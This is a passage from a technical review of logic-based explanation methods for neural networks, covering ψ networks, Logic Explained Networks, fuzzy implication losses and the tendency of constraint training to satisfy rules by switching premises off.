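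The exact training schedule is also a little uncertain. Ciravegna's thesis reprints the 2020 paper's scores and rules but reports 20 epochs on f and 5 on ψ in each stage, while the paper reports 25 and 10.

### Explained classes and the rest

Ciravegna and colleagues plotted F1 on PASCAL-Part separately for the classes with an explanation function and for the others, and found no clear trend in which group gained more. Sometimes only one group improved, and it was not always the explained one. They point out that one explained class can appear in the explanation of another. The unexplained classes can change too, since their outputs are inputs to ψ and training can reduce the constraint loss by changing them.

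On CelebA, the improvements were clearer when the ten explained attributes were separated from the other 35. The explained attributes scored around 80 and the rest around 50. The macro average mostly reflects the 35 attributes that the method was not meant to explain.

### Rules for bicycles, cars and birds

Bicycle gives the cleanest comparison of the two losses, because both of its rules come from explanation functions with one hidden layer. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", and with the second rule slightly simplified, they are:

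Bicycle → Saddle ∨ Handlebar

Bicycle ↔ Chainwheel ∧ ¬Cow ∧ (Handlebar ∨ Saddle)

Motorbikes also have saddles and handlebars, so the first condition is at best necessary. The second adds the chain wheel, which only bicycles have in PASCAL-Part. The equivalence rules for horses and birds also rely on parts that no other object in the data set has, namely hooves and beaks. A sufficient condition needs such a part, so the equivalence loss worked as intended in these examples. But these rules fail easily because the distinctive part may not be visible, for example when a bicycle faces the camera or a horse stands in tall grass.

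Ciravegna and colleagues also cite the rules for cars as evidence that equivalence is more restrictive:

Car → Backside ∨ Mirror ∨ (Window ∧ ¬Coach)

Car ↔ Door ∨ Mirror

This pair is weaker evidence because the second rule comes from a deeper explanation function and neither rule is narrower than the other. A visible door alone satisfies only the second rule, and a visible back side alone satisfies only the first.

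Worse, the second rule can't be correct for vehicles. Cars and buses have identical lists of parts in PASCAL-Part, so a bus with a visible door makes "Door ∨ Mirror" true. The equivalence then holds only if the network also reports a car, or reports neither a door nor a mirror. Adding ¬Bus to the rule would solve this, and ψ already had the bus output as an input. The one-way rule avoids this problem because it holds automatically whenever the car output is off.

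Another formula is "Bird ↔ Beak ∧ ¬Horn". Only cows and sheep have horns in this data set, and few people would mention horns when explaining what a bird is. The horn term may be an artefact of pruning, which leaves every neuron with exactly two inputs even if one would be enough. If the beak and horn detectors are never on together in training, the data don't determine the neuron's output for that combination. An output of 1 gives the formula "Beak", an output of 0 gives "Beak ∧ ¬Horn", and both formulas fit the training images equally well.

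Alternatively, the beak detector may sometimes mistake a horn for a beak, in which case ¬Horn corrects a real error. Counting the images on which both detectors are active would help decide between these explanations. The first seems more likely to me, because ¬Horn also appears in "Aeroplane ↔ AeroplaneBody ∧ ¬Horn", where confusion with a horn is hard to imagine. A bigger weakness of that rule is that explaining an aeroplane by its body is close to copying the class's own output, even though masking hides that output from ψ.

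The rules for boats and chairs are the least useful. Neither object has any annotated parts, so ψ could use only the presence or absence of other things in the picture. The boat rule lists seven things that must be absent: bottle, cat, railway coach, left side, paw, wheel and wing. Most of these detectors are probably off on most photographs, and an empty beach meets the condition as well as a harbour does. This makes the rule similar to the always-on detector in the ten-image example. The chair rule, "Chair → (Table ∧ Sofa) ∨ (Table ∧ ¬Door)", requires a table in every picture of a chair, presumably because of the rooms in which people photograph chairs.

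### Opposites on CelebA

Masking leaves the added opposites available to ψ, so ψ could have explained "Male" as "not Female". The printed rule is instead "Male ↔ ¬WearLipstick ∧ ¬WearNecklace", which counts any woman who wears neither lipstick nor a necklace as male.

Oddly, none of the twelve class-driven rules printed for CelebA uses this shortcut. Perhaps Ciravegna and colleagues also masked the opposites without mentioning it, or left such rules out of the sample. If some explanation functions did use the shortcut, part of the gain on CelebA could come from making pairs of opposite outputs consistent, which may improve accuracy without explaining anything about faces.

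The mutual-information criterion, which masks nothing, did produce rules of this sort. One printed rule for all faces is a long list of alternatives that includes both "Beard" and "¬Beard", so it is true whatever the network does. Another includes "¬Female ∨ ¬Male", which is true unless the network classifies a face as both female and male.

The opposites also provide a free consistency check, and two of the printed equivalences fail it:

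Bald ↔ ¬BlackHair ∧ ¬BrownHair ∧ ¬StraightHair ∧ ¬WavyHair

NotBald ↔ Bangs ∨ BrownHair ∨ WavyHair

The first rule implies that a man with straight black hair and no fringe is not bald, and the second implies that he is not "not bald". If both rules describe the same network, for his portrait either the network's outputs contradict each other or at least one of the rules is wrong.

### Do the formulas match the network?

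All the F1 scores above measure the classifier f, so they would be the same even if the printed formulas were wrong. Ciravegna and colleagues did not report how often a formula agrees with the ψ it came from, or how often "f → formula" fails on test images, although both checks need only the trained network and no new labels. They judged the rules by whether the rules match common expectations, and concluded that they usually do. But a reader will find "Bicycle → Saddle ∨ Handlebar" plausible because of what bicycles are like, whether or not the rule holds for the network. The paper also prints only 24 of the 104 rules that two losses and two depths of ψ give for the 26 explained classes.

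A later chapter of Ciravegna's thesis contains the missing measurement for other data sets. In that chapter, ψ is the classifier itself and predicts a class directly from concepts. The tasks are to predict whether intensive-care patients survive (MIMIC-II), whether a country is an electoral democracy (V-Dem), whether a handwritten digit is even or odd (MNIST), and which of 200 species a bird belongs to (CUB). The last column gives how often the extracted formula matches ψ's predictions on unseen data.

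| Task | Accuracy of ψ (%) | Agreement of formula with ψ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 77.2 | 51.6 |
| V-Dem | 89.8 | 69.7 |
| MNIST even/odd | 99.8 | 65.7 |
| CUB | 91.9 | 77.3 |

The digits are the most striking case, because the network is almost never wrong, yet its formula gives a different answer about a third of the time. On MIMIC-II, which has only two possible answers, the formula predicts the network's answer little better than chance.

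These figures don't transfer directly to the 2020 experiments, because those networks had no separate classifier to explain and kept three or four inputs per neuron instead of two. Still, the figures make it hard to accept the printed rules for objects and faces without checking them. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021), a later paper by the same group, also criticises ψ networks for poor classification accuracy. On these four tasks, accuracy looks like the smaller problem, because ψ stays within five points of an unrestricted network on each, while its formulas lose far more.

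No one tested whether the rules help people. Ciravegna concedes in the thesis that non-experts find logic formulas hard to read, and leaves a user study to future work.

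## Logic Explained Networks and the three kinds of rule

In the 2020 method, an explanation function had to agree with a separate classifier. *Logic Explained Networks*, which appeared in 2021 and then in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, makes the separate classifier optional. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues define a Logic Explained Network (LEN) as any network that takes concept activations between 0 and 1, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class, and yields a logical formula after training. The ψ network of 2020 is one example.

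A LEN learns from a target for each example. If the target is a human label, the LEN is itself the classifier. If the target is the output of another, opaque network (a "black box"), the LEN imitates that network in order to explain it. In both cases the target is fixed during training, so gradient descent can only change the LEN. The 2020 losses compared two outputs that could both change, so gradient descent could repair a broken rule by lowering the bird output.

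Below, y is the target, f is the LEN's output, which has the role ψ had in 2020, and φ is the formula read off the trained network. If that reading is exact, φ is true wherever f exceeds 0.5.

### Three losses and two confusing names

The paper offers a loss for each kind of rule, summed over the training examples:

| Name in the paper | Loss on one example | Rule | The formula is |
|---|---|---|---|
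| IF | max{0, y − f} | y → φ | necessary for the class |
| Only IF | max{0, f − y} | φ → y | sufficient for the class |
| IFF | −y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f) | y ↔ φ | necessary and sufficient |

The names IF and Only IF are easy to misread because their subject is the formula, not the class. The paper's IF rule means "the formula φ is true if the example is a bird", or bird → φ. This is the class-to-concept implication, which makes the concepts necessary for the class. In "it is a bird if it has a beak", by contrast, the beak is sufficient. The paper's Only IF rule is the concept-to-class implication, φ → bird. IFF has its usual meaning, "if and only if".

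The IFF loss is ordinary cross-entropy. (The paper prints it without the minus signs, but minimising that version would push every output away from its label.)

### A one-way loss uses only half the labels

Labels are either 0 or 1, and putting these values into the losses gives a simple picture.

| Loss | On a positive example (y = 1) | On a negative example (y = 0) | Constant output with zero loss |
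|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 1 − f | 0 | f = 1 |
| Only IF | 0 | f | f = 0 |
| IFF | −log f | −log(1 − f) | none, if both kinds of example occur |

Only birds contribute to the IF loss. Non-birds add nothing whether f is 0 or 1, so a network that answers "bird" to everything satisfies it perfectly. The Only IF loss depends only on non-birds, and a network that never answers "bird" satisfies it vacuously. These are the always-on and never-on detectors from the ten-image example, but here they exactly minimise the whole training objective, because no other task loss penalises them.

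Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that both one-way losses need further conditions to rule out constant solutions, and they suggest that f "could have a fixed bias equal to 1 or no biases at all". The bias is the constant that a neuron adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. They do not say which suggestion applies to which loss, and a small calculation indicates that the choice matters a lot.

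One example is the task of deciding whether a handwritten digit is even. The concepts are ten perfect digit detectors, so exactly one is on for each image, and the LEN is a single sigmoid neuron with an L1 penalty on its weights. Under the IF loss, the network trains only on even digits. The weights for even digits grow, and the L1 penalty shrinks the weights for odd digits to zero. The output on an odd digit is then the sigmoid of the bias alone. With no bias, that is exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the cut-off, so φ is "0, 2, 4, 6 or 8". With a bias of 1, it is 0.73, so φ is true of every image.

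Under the Only IF loss, the odd digits get negative weights and the weights of the even digits shrink to zero. The formula is then correct with a bias of 1, but never true without a bias.

| Loss | No bias | Bias fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| IF | even digits | always on |
| Only IF | never on | even digits |

So each suggestion makes one loss work and the other fail, at least in this small network. Even the IF loss without a bias only barely works, because the odd digits are exactly at the cut-off and a stray weight of 0.01 would push them over it. A bias of −1 would be safer, since it puts them at 0.27. The result also depends on the L1 penalty. Without it, large positive weights on all ten digits would switch f on for every image, because some digit is always present.

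Fixing the bias also does not address concepts that are too common to be informative. In the ten-image example, Wing, Feathers and Always-on are all active on the four birds. If their weights start out equal, the IF loss gives them equal gradients, even though Feathers matches the class exactly and Always-on carries no information about it. The three concepts differ only on images 5 to 10, which do not contribute to the loss.

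A more reliable way to get a one-way rule is to keep both positive and negative examples but weight them unequally. Suppose a fraction p of the examples with a given combination of concepts are positive, and cross-entropy counts each positive example α times. The best output for that combination is αp / (αp + 1 − p), which exceeds 0.5 when p is above 1/(1 + α). With α = 9, φ includes every combination that is positive more than 10% of the time, so it covers nearly all of the class. Counting each negative example nine times instead restricts φ to combinations that are positive more than 90% of the time. In both cases, constant outputs are no longer optimal unless the class is extremely common or rare.

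The calculation also shows that the direction of a rule matters only when some combinations of concepts are ambiguous. If every combination is either always or never a bird, the formula can match the class exactly and so satisfy all three rules. A one-way rule is useful when a combination such as "wings, but no visible beak" fits both the hidden bird and the aeroplane.

### Why cross-entropy expresses an equivalence

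The derivation uses a different fuzzy implication from the Łukasiewicz one behind the 2020 losses. It gives A → B the truth value 1 − a + ab, where a and b are the truth values of A and B. This is 0 when a = 1 and b = 0, and 1 in the other three rows of the truth table.

Let f stand for the truth value of φ. Then

y → φ has truth value 1 − y + yf

φ → y has truth value 1 − f + fy.

An equivalence holds when both implications hold, and fuzzy logic can represent "and" as multiplication. The two implications have truth values f and 1 on a positive example, and 1 and 1 − f on a negative example, so their product is f on positives and 1 − f on negatives. The negative logarithm of this product is −log f on positives and −log(1 − f) on negatives, which is cross-entropy. Summing it over the examples gives the negative logarithm of the product of all their truth values, so "for every x" is also treated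 as multiplication.

Training with an equivalence constraint against labels is thus ordinary supervised training, and it gives the network no extra information. At a cut-off of 0.5, the rule between y and f fails on exactly the examples that the network misclassifies. A LEN differs from a plain classifier because its training pushes it towards using few concepts and a formula is extracted from it afterwards.

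Cross-entropy penalizes a large exception more heavily, relative to small errors, than the 2020 equivalence loss |f − ψ|, which is at most 1 for any single image. A positive example with f = 0.001 has a cross-entropy loss of 6.9, more than the total for three hundred positives with f = 0.98. Under the absolute difference, the total loss for those three hundred would be six times the loss for the example with f = 0.001.

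The identity holds only for targets of exactly 0 or 1, and a black box usually returns something in between. For a target of 0.6, cross-entropy is lowest at f = 0.6, where f matches the black box. The product of the two implications is highest at about f = 0.92, so training on it would exaggerate the black box's confidence. Cross-entropy is the better choice here because it gives a more accurate imitation, rather than for any logical reason.

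*Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2023), a later overview of the family, keeps cross-entropy and the unsupervised mutual-information criterion, and mentions other kinds of implication only briefly, citing the 2020 work. Its formula for cross-entropy contains only the term for positive examples, y log f. That is fine if the class outputs must sum to a fixed total, as they do under a softmax, because raising one output then lowers the others. With an independent sigmoid for each class, the same term would be a logarithmic version of the IF loss, and f = 1 everywhere would minimise it (once the missing minus sign is restored). The output layer, as well as the loss formula, can therefore affect whether a loss expresses an implication or an equivalence.

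### From truth table to formula

The paper's running example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. Suppose a trained LEN gives these outputs:

| c₁ | c₂ | f | f > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.97 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | no |

For every row where the answer is yes, the method writes down which concepts are present and which are absent, and joins the results with "or". This gives

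φ = (¬c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂).

The same formula can also be written as (c₁ ∨ c₂) ∧ (¬c₁ ∨ ¬c₂), meaning "at least one, but not both". Each bracket in the "or" form is sufficient for the class, and each bracket in the "and" form is necessary. An accurate equivalence therefore provides both kinds of one-way rule without further training, although converting one form into the other can make the formula exponentially longer.

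XOR also shows that each one-way loss allows several truth tables. Of the sixteen possible for two concepts, four satisfy the IF rule, namely XOR, "or", "not both" and "always". Four satisfy the Only IF rule, namely XOR, "only c₁", "only c₂" and "never", and XOR is the only table in both groups.

With many concepts, the whole table is too long to write out, so a LEN uses only the rows that occur in the training set. The formula is false on every other combination, even where the network would output true. Many examples share a row, so the list usually has fewer rows than there are examples, but it can still be too long to read.

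Two shortcuts make the formula readable, but both can break the equivalence. The first is to leave out rows. The overview describes keeping only the most frequent rows, or adding a row only if it improves accuracy on validation data. Dropping a row shrinks the formula's active region, so the formula is no longer necessary for a positive answer. If "even" loses the row for 8, the formula disagrees with the network on about one digit in ten. The second shortcut is to leave unimportant concepts out of a row. This enlarges the active region, so the formula may no longer be sufficient for a positive answer. A rule printed with a double arrow may therefore hold in only one direction, or in neither.

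The choice of network decides where the simplification happens. The paper compares three kinds, and the ratings below are those of its authors.

| Network | What it prunes | Ability to learn | Quality of explanations | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | the inputs of every neuron | low | low | very high |
| µ | whole concepts, for all neurons at once | high | very high | high |
| ReLU | concepts separately for each example, after training | very high | high | low |

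A µ network prunes less drastically than a ψ network. It measures the total strength of the connections leaving each concept, divides each total by the largest, drops every concept that scores below 0.5, and continues training with the rest. Its hidden neurons can be arbitrarily complex, because the truth table includes only the input concepts and the network's output.

In the ReLU network, each ReLU neuron either returns zero or passes its weighted sum on unchanged. Deleting the neurons that return zero for a given input leaves a single linear function of the concepts, and the concepts with the largest weights in that function explain the prediction for that input. The network loses no capacity this way, but an input that activates different neurons has a different linear function and perhaps a different explanation.

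An alternative is to read the formula from the weights, which requires no table of examples. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) describes a layer in which a recursive search finds every set of weights whose sum exceeds minus the bias. For example, if three concepts have weights 3, 2 and 2 and the bias is −2.5, the first weight alone exceeds 2.5, and so does the sum of the other two, so the rule is x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃). For binary inputs and non-negative weights, the rule describes the neuron exactly, even on input combinations that never occurred in training.

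### What the experiments tested

Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues report that LENs often classify better than decision trees and Bayesian rule lists (ordered lists of if-then rules), and that LENs' explanations are more compact. The tasks include the four on which ψ's formulas agreed with ψ only 52% to 77% of the time. Those figures probably understate what µ and ReLU networks can do, because ψ's own inventors rate it lowest among LENs for explanations.

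Papers often call this agreement between a formula and its network "fidelity". When a LEN explains a black box, the LEN may also differ from the black box, so a formula can match the LEN perfectly and still misdescribe the black box. One advantage of the black-box setting is that anyone can check "y → φ" on new, unlabelled inputs by running the black box. When the targets are labels, y is only what the paper calls a "virtual predicate", and somebody must label new inputs to check the rule on them.

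The supervised experiments focus on the IFF rule, so they are evidence about supervised training with few concepts and a formula at the end. They don't show how well the IF and Only IF losses work, or whether the restrictions on the bias prevent trivial solutions. The best evidence for one-way losses on real images is still the 2020 experiments on object parts and faces, where a label loss on ψ supplemented the implication loss.

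### Containment as a weight

Later work mostly builds logical relations into the network and trains it with ordinary losses. The most literal example is the Neural Logic Networks of Perreault and colleagues, in which a weight is the estimated probability that one set contains another.

A neuron for "green ball" might take the concepts green, ball and heavy as inputs. Each concept has a weight A between 0 and 1, the probability that the concept is necessary. An object counts as a green ball if every concept is either unnecessary or present. A concept that is present with probability c meets this condition with probability 1 − A + Ac, and the neuron multiplies these probabilities across concepts, treating them as independent. The expression 1 − A + Ac is the same fuzzy implication as in the cross-entropy derivation, here meaning "if the concept is necessary, then it is present".

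With weights of 1, 1 and 0 and concept values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the output is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. If the third weight were 0.5, so that the rule partly required green balls to be heavy, the last factor would be 0.55 and the output would fall to 0.40.

A weight of exactly 1 makes the factor equal to c, and no other factor can exceed 1, so the output never exceeds the concept's value on any input. The class-to-concept implication therefore holds at every cut-off by construction, whereas a constraint loss of zero guarantees it only on the training examples. In "or" neurons, a weight of 1 makes a concept sufficient rather than necessary. Negative weights represent the absence of a concept, and a bias covers relevant facts missing from the data. For example, if the data include shape but not colour, the bias can represent how likely a ball is to be green.

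The clearest result is on tic-tac-toe, where the network recovered the rules of the game exactly, given only final boards and whether × had won. An earlier logical network with a linear output layer spread the same knowledge over many neurons, so people could not read the rules from it. The method also improved on previous results in discovering Boolean networks, which are systems of on-or-off variables that update one another by logical rules. Tic-tac-toe is a favourable case, though, because the squares of the board are perfectly reliable concepts and the true rule is short and has no exceptions. These conditions rarely hold for detectors of concepts such as beaks in photographs.

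### Implications between concepts

Two recent models learn implications among the concepts themselves. Both are concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from an image and then predict the class from those concepts alone.

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) inserts a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the classes. Each gate takes two concepts and computes all sixteen two-input operations in fuzzy form, including "and", XOR and "implies". It learns a weight for each operation and returns the largest weighted result. A linear layer adds up the gates' outputs to score the classes. The training loss contains only the usual terms for concepts and classes, with no constraint loss.

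Compared with a plain concept bottleneck model, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.1% on bird species (CUB), from 88.8% to 90.0% on animals (AwA2) and from 55.4% to 68.5% on the everyday images of CIFAR100. On CIFAR100, replacing the linear layer with a small ordinary network reached 65.0%, so most of the gain there comes from nonlinearity rather than from logic in particular. On birds, the same replacement lowered accuracy to 72.6%, so the gates appear more useful there.

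When Vemuri and colleagues gave both methods the annotated bird concepts directly, their logic-gate model scored 64% and a ψ network scored 51%. The ψ network had scored 91.9% on bird species in Ciravegna's thesis, so the two set-ups must differ considerably. The logic-gate model also did worse with the annotations than with its own concept detectors (81%), perhaps because the annotations of single photographs are noisy or because the detectors' outputs carry information about the species beyond the concepts they are named after.

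On synthetic data with a known rule, the model recovered XOR exactly, using 16 parameters against 180 for a competing rule learner. Rules learned from real images need more careful interpretation. One learned gate for the ringed kingfisher is "spotted wing implies black upper parts", which is true of every bird without spotted wings. In one of the paper's illustrations, "mammal implies tetrapod" supports the class "cat", but the rule holds for all animals, including goldfish, so it can't help to recognise a cat. A gate's name can also mislead. A gate with weights of 0.6 on XOR and 0.4 on "and" returns 0.4 when both concepts are present, where a pure XOR would return 0. Since the classes are weighted sums of gates, no single gate has to be necessary or sufficient for a class.

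*ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses relations between concepts to repair unreliable concept predictions. For each pair of concepts, the model stores the strength of three relations: co-occurrence (both present or both absent), implication (one supports the other) and exclusion (never both present). It starts from counts in the training data. Implication from A to B gets a high value if A occurs without B much less often than it would if the two were independent, and B without A is not equally rare.

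This comparison guards well against vacuous rules. If a detector never fires, or a conclusion is always true, the expected number of violations is zero, so finding none is no evidence and the implication starts at zero. The formula also accounts for sample size, so the ten images would be too few to support "Bird → Wing". With a thousand images in the same proportions, 160 birds without wings would be expected by chance. Since there would be none, the implication would start at about 0.59.

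But co-occurrence between Bird and Wing would also start at about 0.59, even though a third of the winged things are not birds. An extra loss term is meant to keep the relations distinct during training. It penalises pairs that have both exclusion and co-occurrence, or both exclusion and implication. It also penalises strong implications in both directions unless co-occurrence is strong too, which fits the definition of equivalence as two opposite implications. But it does not penalise a one-way implication that also counts as co-occurrence. The published ablations remove relations and gates but keep this term, and the search over its weight tried only 0.1 and 1, so its own contribution is unknown.

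The model departs further from logic in how it uses an implication, which it treats as a one-way association. If Bird → Wing is strong and the bird output is high, the model raises the wing output, as it should. If the bird output is low, the model lowers the wing output, exactly as it does for co-occurrence. This would make wings less believable for an aeroplane, which has wings but is not a bird. The implication channel also lacks the valid inference from "no wings" to "no bird".

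It works well as a repair mechanism. Sui and colleagues corrupted between 0% and 100% of the concept predictions on blood cells, birds and synthetic login records, and averaged accuracy over the levels of corruption. When they flipped predictions, the model got 76.0% of concepts and 57.6% of classes right, compared with 56.4% and 36.1% for the best competitor. The test marks the flipped entries as unreliable, which helps the model a lot, and real errors are seldom marked this way.

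Implication contributes less to class accuracy than co-occurrence does. With half of the blood-cell concepts flipped, removing implication lowered class accuracy from 76.0% to 71.8%, while removing co-occurrence lowered it to 59.8%. On birds, removing implication lowered class accuracy by 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs.

For the login records, where the true relations are known, the two strongest implications are correct: a successful login implies a verified password and a verified second factor. For the birds, one of the two strongest is that a yellow forehead implies a bill shorter than the head, with a strength of 0.92. That may well hold for the 200 species in the data, but it depends on which birds the collection contains, and one bird with a yellow forehead and a long bill would refute it.

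## Why training often satisfies a rule by switching its premise off

The truth value of a fuzzy implication A → B never increases when A rises and never decreases when B rises. Its loss can therefore lower the premise A or raise the conclusion B, but only something else in training, such as labels, can raise the premise. Without that, the premise can only fall, and once it is off on every image, the rule holds vacuously. How strongly the loss pushes on each side depends on the formula used for the implication.

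### Four ways to correct a white raven

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, use the rule "all ravens are black", or Raven → Black. Suppose a network reports a raven that is not black. There are four possible responses:

- Trust "raven" and conclude that the object is black (modus ponens).
- Trust "not black" and conclude that the object is not a raven (modus tollens).
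- Distrust both reports and conclude that it is something black other than a raven.
- Accept it as an exception, since a few white ravens do exist.

Van Krieken and colleagues consider the third response fairly useless, and we can't tell from the network's outputs alone when the fourth is right. Of the other two, modus tollens is more likely to be right, because there are far more non-black things that aren't ravens than there are ravens.

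This imbalance resembles Hempel's raven paradox in the philosophy of science. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. Constraint losses have a similar problem. A network that predicts a thousand black ravens and one white raven gets the same score as one that predicts a thousand white shoes and one white raven, although only the first predicts any ravens that follow the rule.

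### How three formulas divide the gradient

Let x be the premise's output and y the conclusion's. The Reichenbach implication, 1 − x + xy, is the one behind the cross-entropy derivation for Logic Explained Networks. The Łukasiewicz implication, min{1, 1 − x + y}, is the one behind the 2020 losses. The third formula, max{1 − x, y}, goes by the name Kleene-Dienes. If the loss is one minus the truth value, its gradient has these strengths:

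| x | y | Situation | Reichenbach: premise down / conclusion up | Łukasiewicz | Kleene-Dienes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | rule broken | 0.8 / 0.9 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | rule irrelevant | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | rule irrelevant | 0.95 / 0.1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

The Reichenbach loss lowers the premise with strength 1 − y and raises the conclusion with strength x. This is a sensible translation of the two kinds of inference, because the surer the network is of "raven", the harder the loss raises "black", and the surer it is of "not black", the harder the loss lowers "raven". But the white teapot in the second row gives no reason to change anything, and the loss still lowers "raven" with strength 0.9 and raises "black" with only 0.1. In most data sets, most images are like the teapot for any given rule, in that neither the premise nor the conclusion is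 true of them.

Łukasiewicz has no gradient in the second row because it is satisfied whenever x ≤ y. But if y were slightly lower, both sides would get the full gradient, so the loss would also raise "black" on the white teapot. Kleene-Dienes changes whichever side is already closer to satisfying the rule. In the first row it raises the conclusion, but at y = 0.05 it would lower the premise instead.

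The formulas also differ in which outputs give zero loss. The Reichenbach loss, x(1 − y), is zero only if the premise is exactly 0 or the conclusion exactly 1. An image with both outputs at 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, so training keeps moving the outputs towards one of these extremes. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) describes a similar bias towards definite answers in the product version of "or", from which Reichenbach derives. Łukasiewicz lacks this bias, but its gradient vanishes over large areas. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) criticises fuzzy implications with no gradient when x ≤ y, and reports that most fuzzy logics did worse than other ways of turning logic into a loss. It acknowledges that the range of truth values may explain part of the difference. The Łukasiewicz penalty is still used in *NASP-T* (2025),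 a classifier for aviation safety reports, for rules such as "engine failure → emergency landing", which has a weight of 0.85 to reflect confidence in the rule.

The table leaves out the slope of the sigmoid, which is x(1 − x) for the premise. With the slope included and y = 0.1, the Reichenbach push on the premise is 0.009 at x = 0.01, 0.081 at x = 0.1 and 0.225 at x = 0.5. The push is therefore small for images scored as clearly not ravens and largest for ravens scored near 0.5. A raven partly hidden by a branch can get such a score, and the push on it is strongest if the detector for the conclusion also misses.

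### On handwritten digits, lowering the premise helped

Van Krieken and colleagues tested the formulas on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with labels for 1% of the images. The network recognised digits and judged whether two images show the same digit. The rules linked these outputs. For example, two zeros are the same digit, and if one image is a zero and the other shows the same digit, the other is a zero too. The last three columns below show the share of the gradient that went to the conclusion, and how often the gradients for the premise and the conclusion pointed towards the correct answer.

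| Formula | Accuracy (%) | Share to conclusion | Correct on conclusion | Correct on premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 95.0 | | | |
| Reichenbach | 96.9 | 8% | 85% | 99% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0 | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 96.1 | 10% | 88% | 97% |
| Goguen | 94.0 | 86% | 1% | 97% |
| Gödel | 90.6 | 100% | 7% | |

The most informative comparison is between Łukasiewicz and Gödel, which have identical gradients on the conclusion but differ on the premise, where Gödel has none. Removing the premise gradient lowered performance by 6.4 points and left the network worse than training with labels alone. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that much of the useful learning came from lowering the truth values of premises, and that researchers should embrace this effect.

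The 97% and 99% in the last column are close to what chance would give. Two random digits are both zeros only about once in a hundred pairs, so lowering "both are zeros" at random would be right 99% of the time. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), the longer version of the study, therefore counts a formula as beating chance only if it scores more than 99% on the premise and more than 10% on the conclusion.

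To weaken the gradient on irrelevant examples, van Krieken and colleagues also passed the Reichenbach value through an S-shaped curve that flattens near "fully true". This "sigmoidal" version had the highest accuracy, 97.3%, but in the longer study it reached that figure only with plain gradient descent. With the Adam optimiser, it tied with ordinary Reichenbach at 96.3%.

All these networks had labels for every digit. The labels kept raising the digit outputs on real zeros and nines, so the rules could lower those outputs on other inputs without switching them off entirely. A premise without labels lacks this safeguard.

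### Implication bias

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, introduced the term "implication bias" for the tendency to satisfy rules by negating their premises. They formally define a loss as having this bias if, for every premise value x just above zero, there is some conclusion value y at which raising x makes the implication less true.

This definition is very broad. The Reichenbach, Kleene-Dienes and Łukasiewicz implications all meet it (Łukasiewicz does, for example, at x = 0.05 and y = 0). It doesn't measure how strong the bias is, so even a loss of x²(1 − y)², which has almost no gradient near x = 0, counts as biased.

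For their demonstration, they generated points in four clusters, each with its own colour and shape: blue circles, green squares, red triangles and grey stars. A small network predicted both attributes, but only shapes had labels. The constraint loss used the Reichenbach formula and a single rule, either Blue → Circle or Circle → Blue, both of which are true of the data.

The network at first recognised the colours correctly, but after training with the rule, it no longer predicted blue for any point. The rule Blue → Circle has almost no effect on the blue circles, where y is close to 1. On the other three clusters, y is close to 0, and the rule lowers "blue" at nearly full strength. Because the clusters share the network's weights and no colour label raises "blue", the output falls for the blue circles as well.

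A network can get the premise wrong even when the premise has labels. One trained network, apparently the one with the rule Circle → Blue, also misclassified shapes, although shapes were labeled. He et al. attribute this to the constraint loss overriding the task loss.

For concepts and classes, the direction of the arrow therefore determines which output is at risk. In class → concepts the premise is the class, which normally has labels. In concepts → class it is the concept detector, and concept labels are often scarce. A concept-to-class implication such as Beak → Bird is thus the more likely of the two to end with a detector that never fires. (The 2020 method trained only the other direction and the equivalence, with some labels on every output.)

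### Shrinking the small losses

He et al. keep the fuzzy formula but change how they combine the losses from different examples. They reason that an example with a small loss either satisfies the rule properly or has little to do with it. They tried three versions: "Hinge" ignores every loss below a threshold ε and averages the rest, "L2" squares every loss, and the third squares only the losses below ε.

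For example, a batch of a hundred images might contain ninety that are irrelevant to the rule (x = y = 0.1) and ten that break it (x = 0.9, y = 0.1). With the loss x(1 − y), the gradient on the premise x is 0.9 for every image, so the irrelevant images supply 81 of the total of 90. Squaring the loss multiplies each gradient by twice the original loss, a factor of 0.18 for an irrelevant image and 1.62 for a violation, so each group supplies half of the new total. With a hinge at 0.1 instead, only the ten violations would contribute to the gradient.

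On those ten violations, though, the loss still pushes the premise down exactly as strongly as it pushes the conclusion up. The remedy deals with the many irrelevant examples but doesn't determine whether training should lower the premise or raise the conclusion on the relevant ones.

The threshold ε has to be chosen with some care. In a test on sums of handwritten digits with an incomplete set of rules, accuracy dropped once ε fell to about 0.001. Above that, it declined only slightly as ε grew, perhaps because a high threshold also discards useful examples.

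### Large gains on sums, tiny gains on categories

He and colleagues compared their loss with the ordinary fuzzy loss and with the semantic loss. The semantic loss treats the outputs as independent probabilities, adds up the probability of every combination that satisfies the rule, and takes the negative logarithm. For A → B, the only forbidden combination is A without B, which has probability x(1 − y), so the loss is −log(1 − x + xy). For a single rule, this is the negative logarithm of the Reichenbach truth value.

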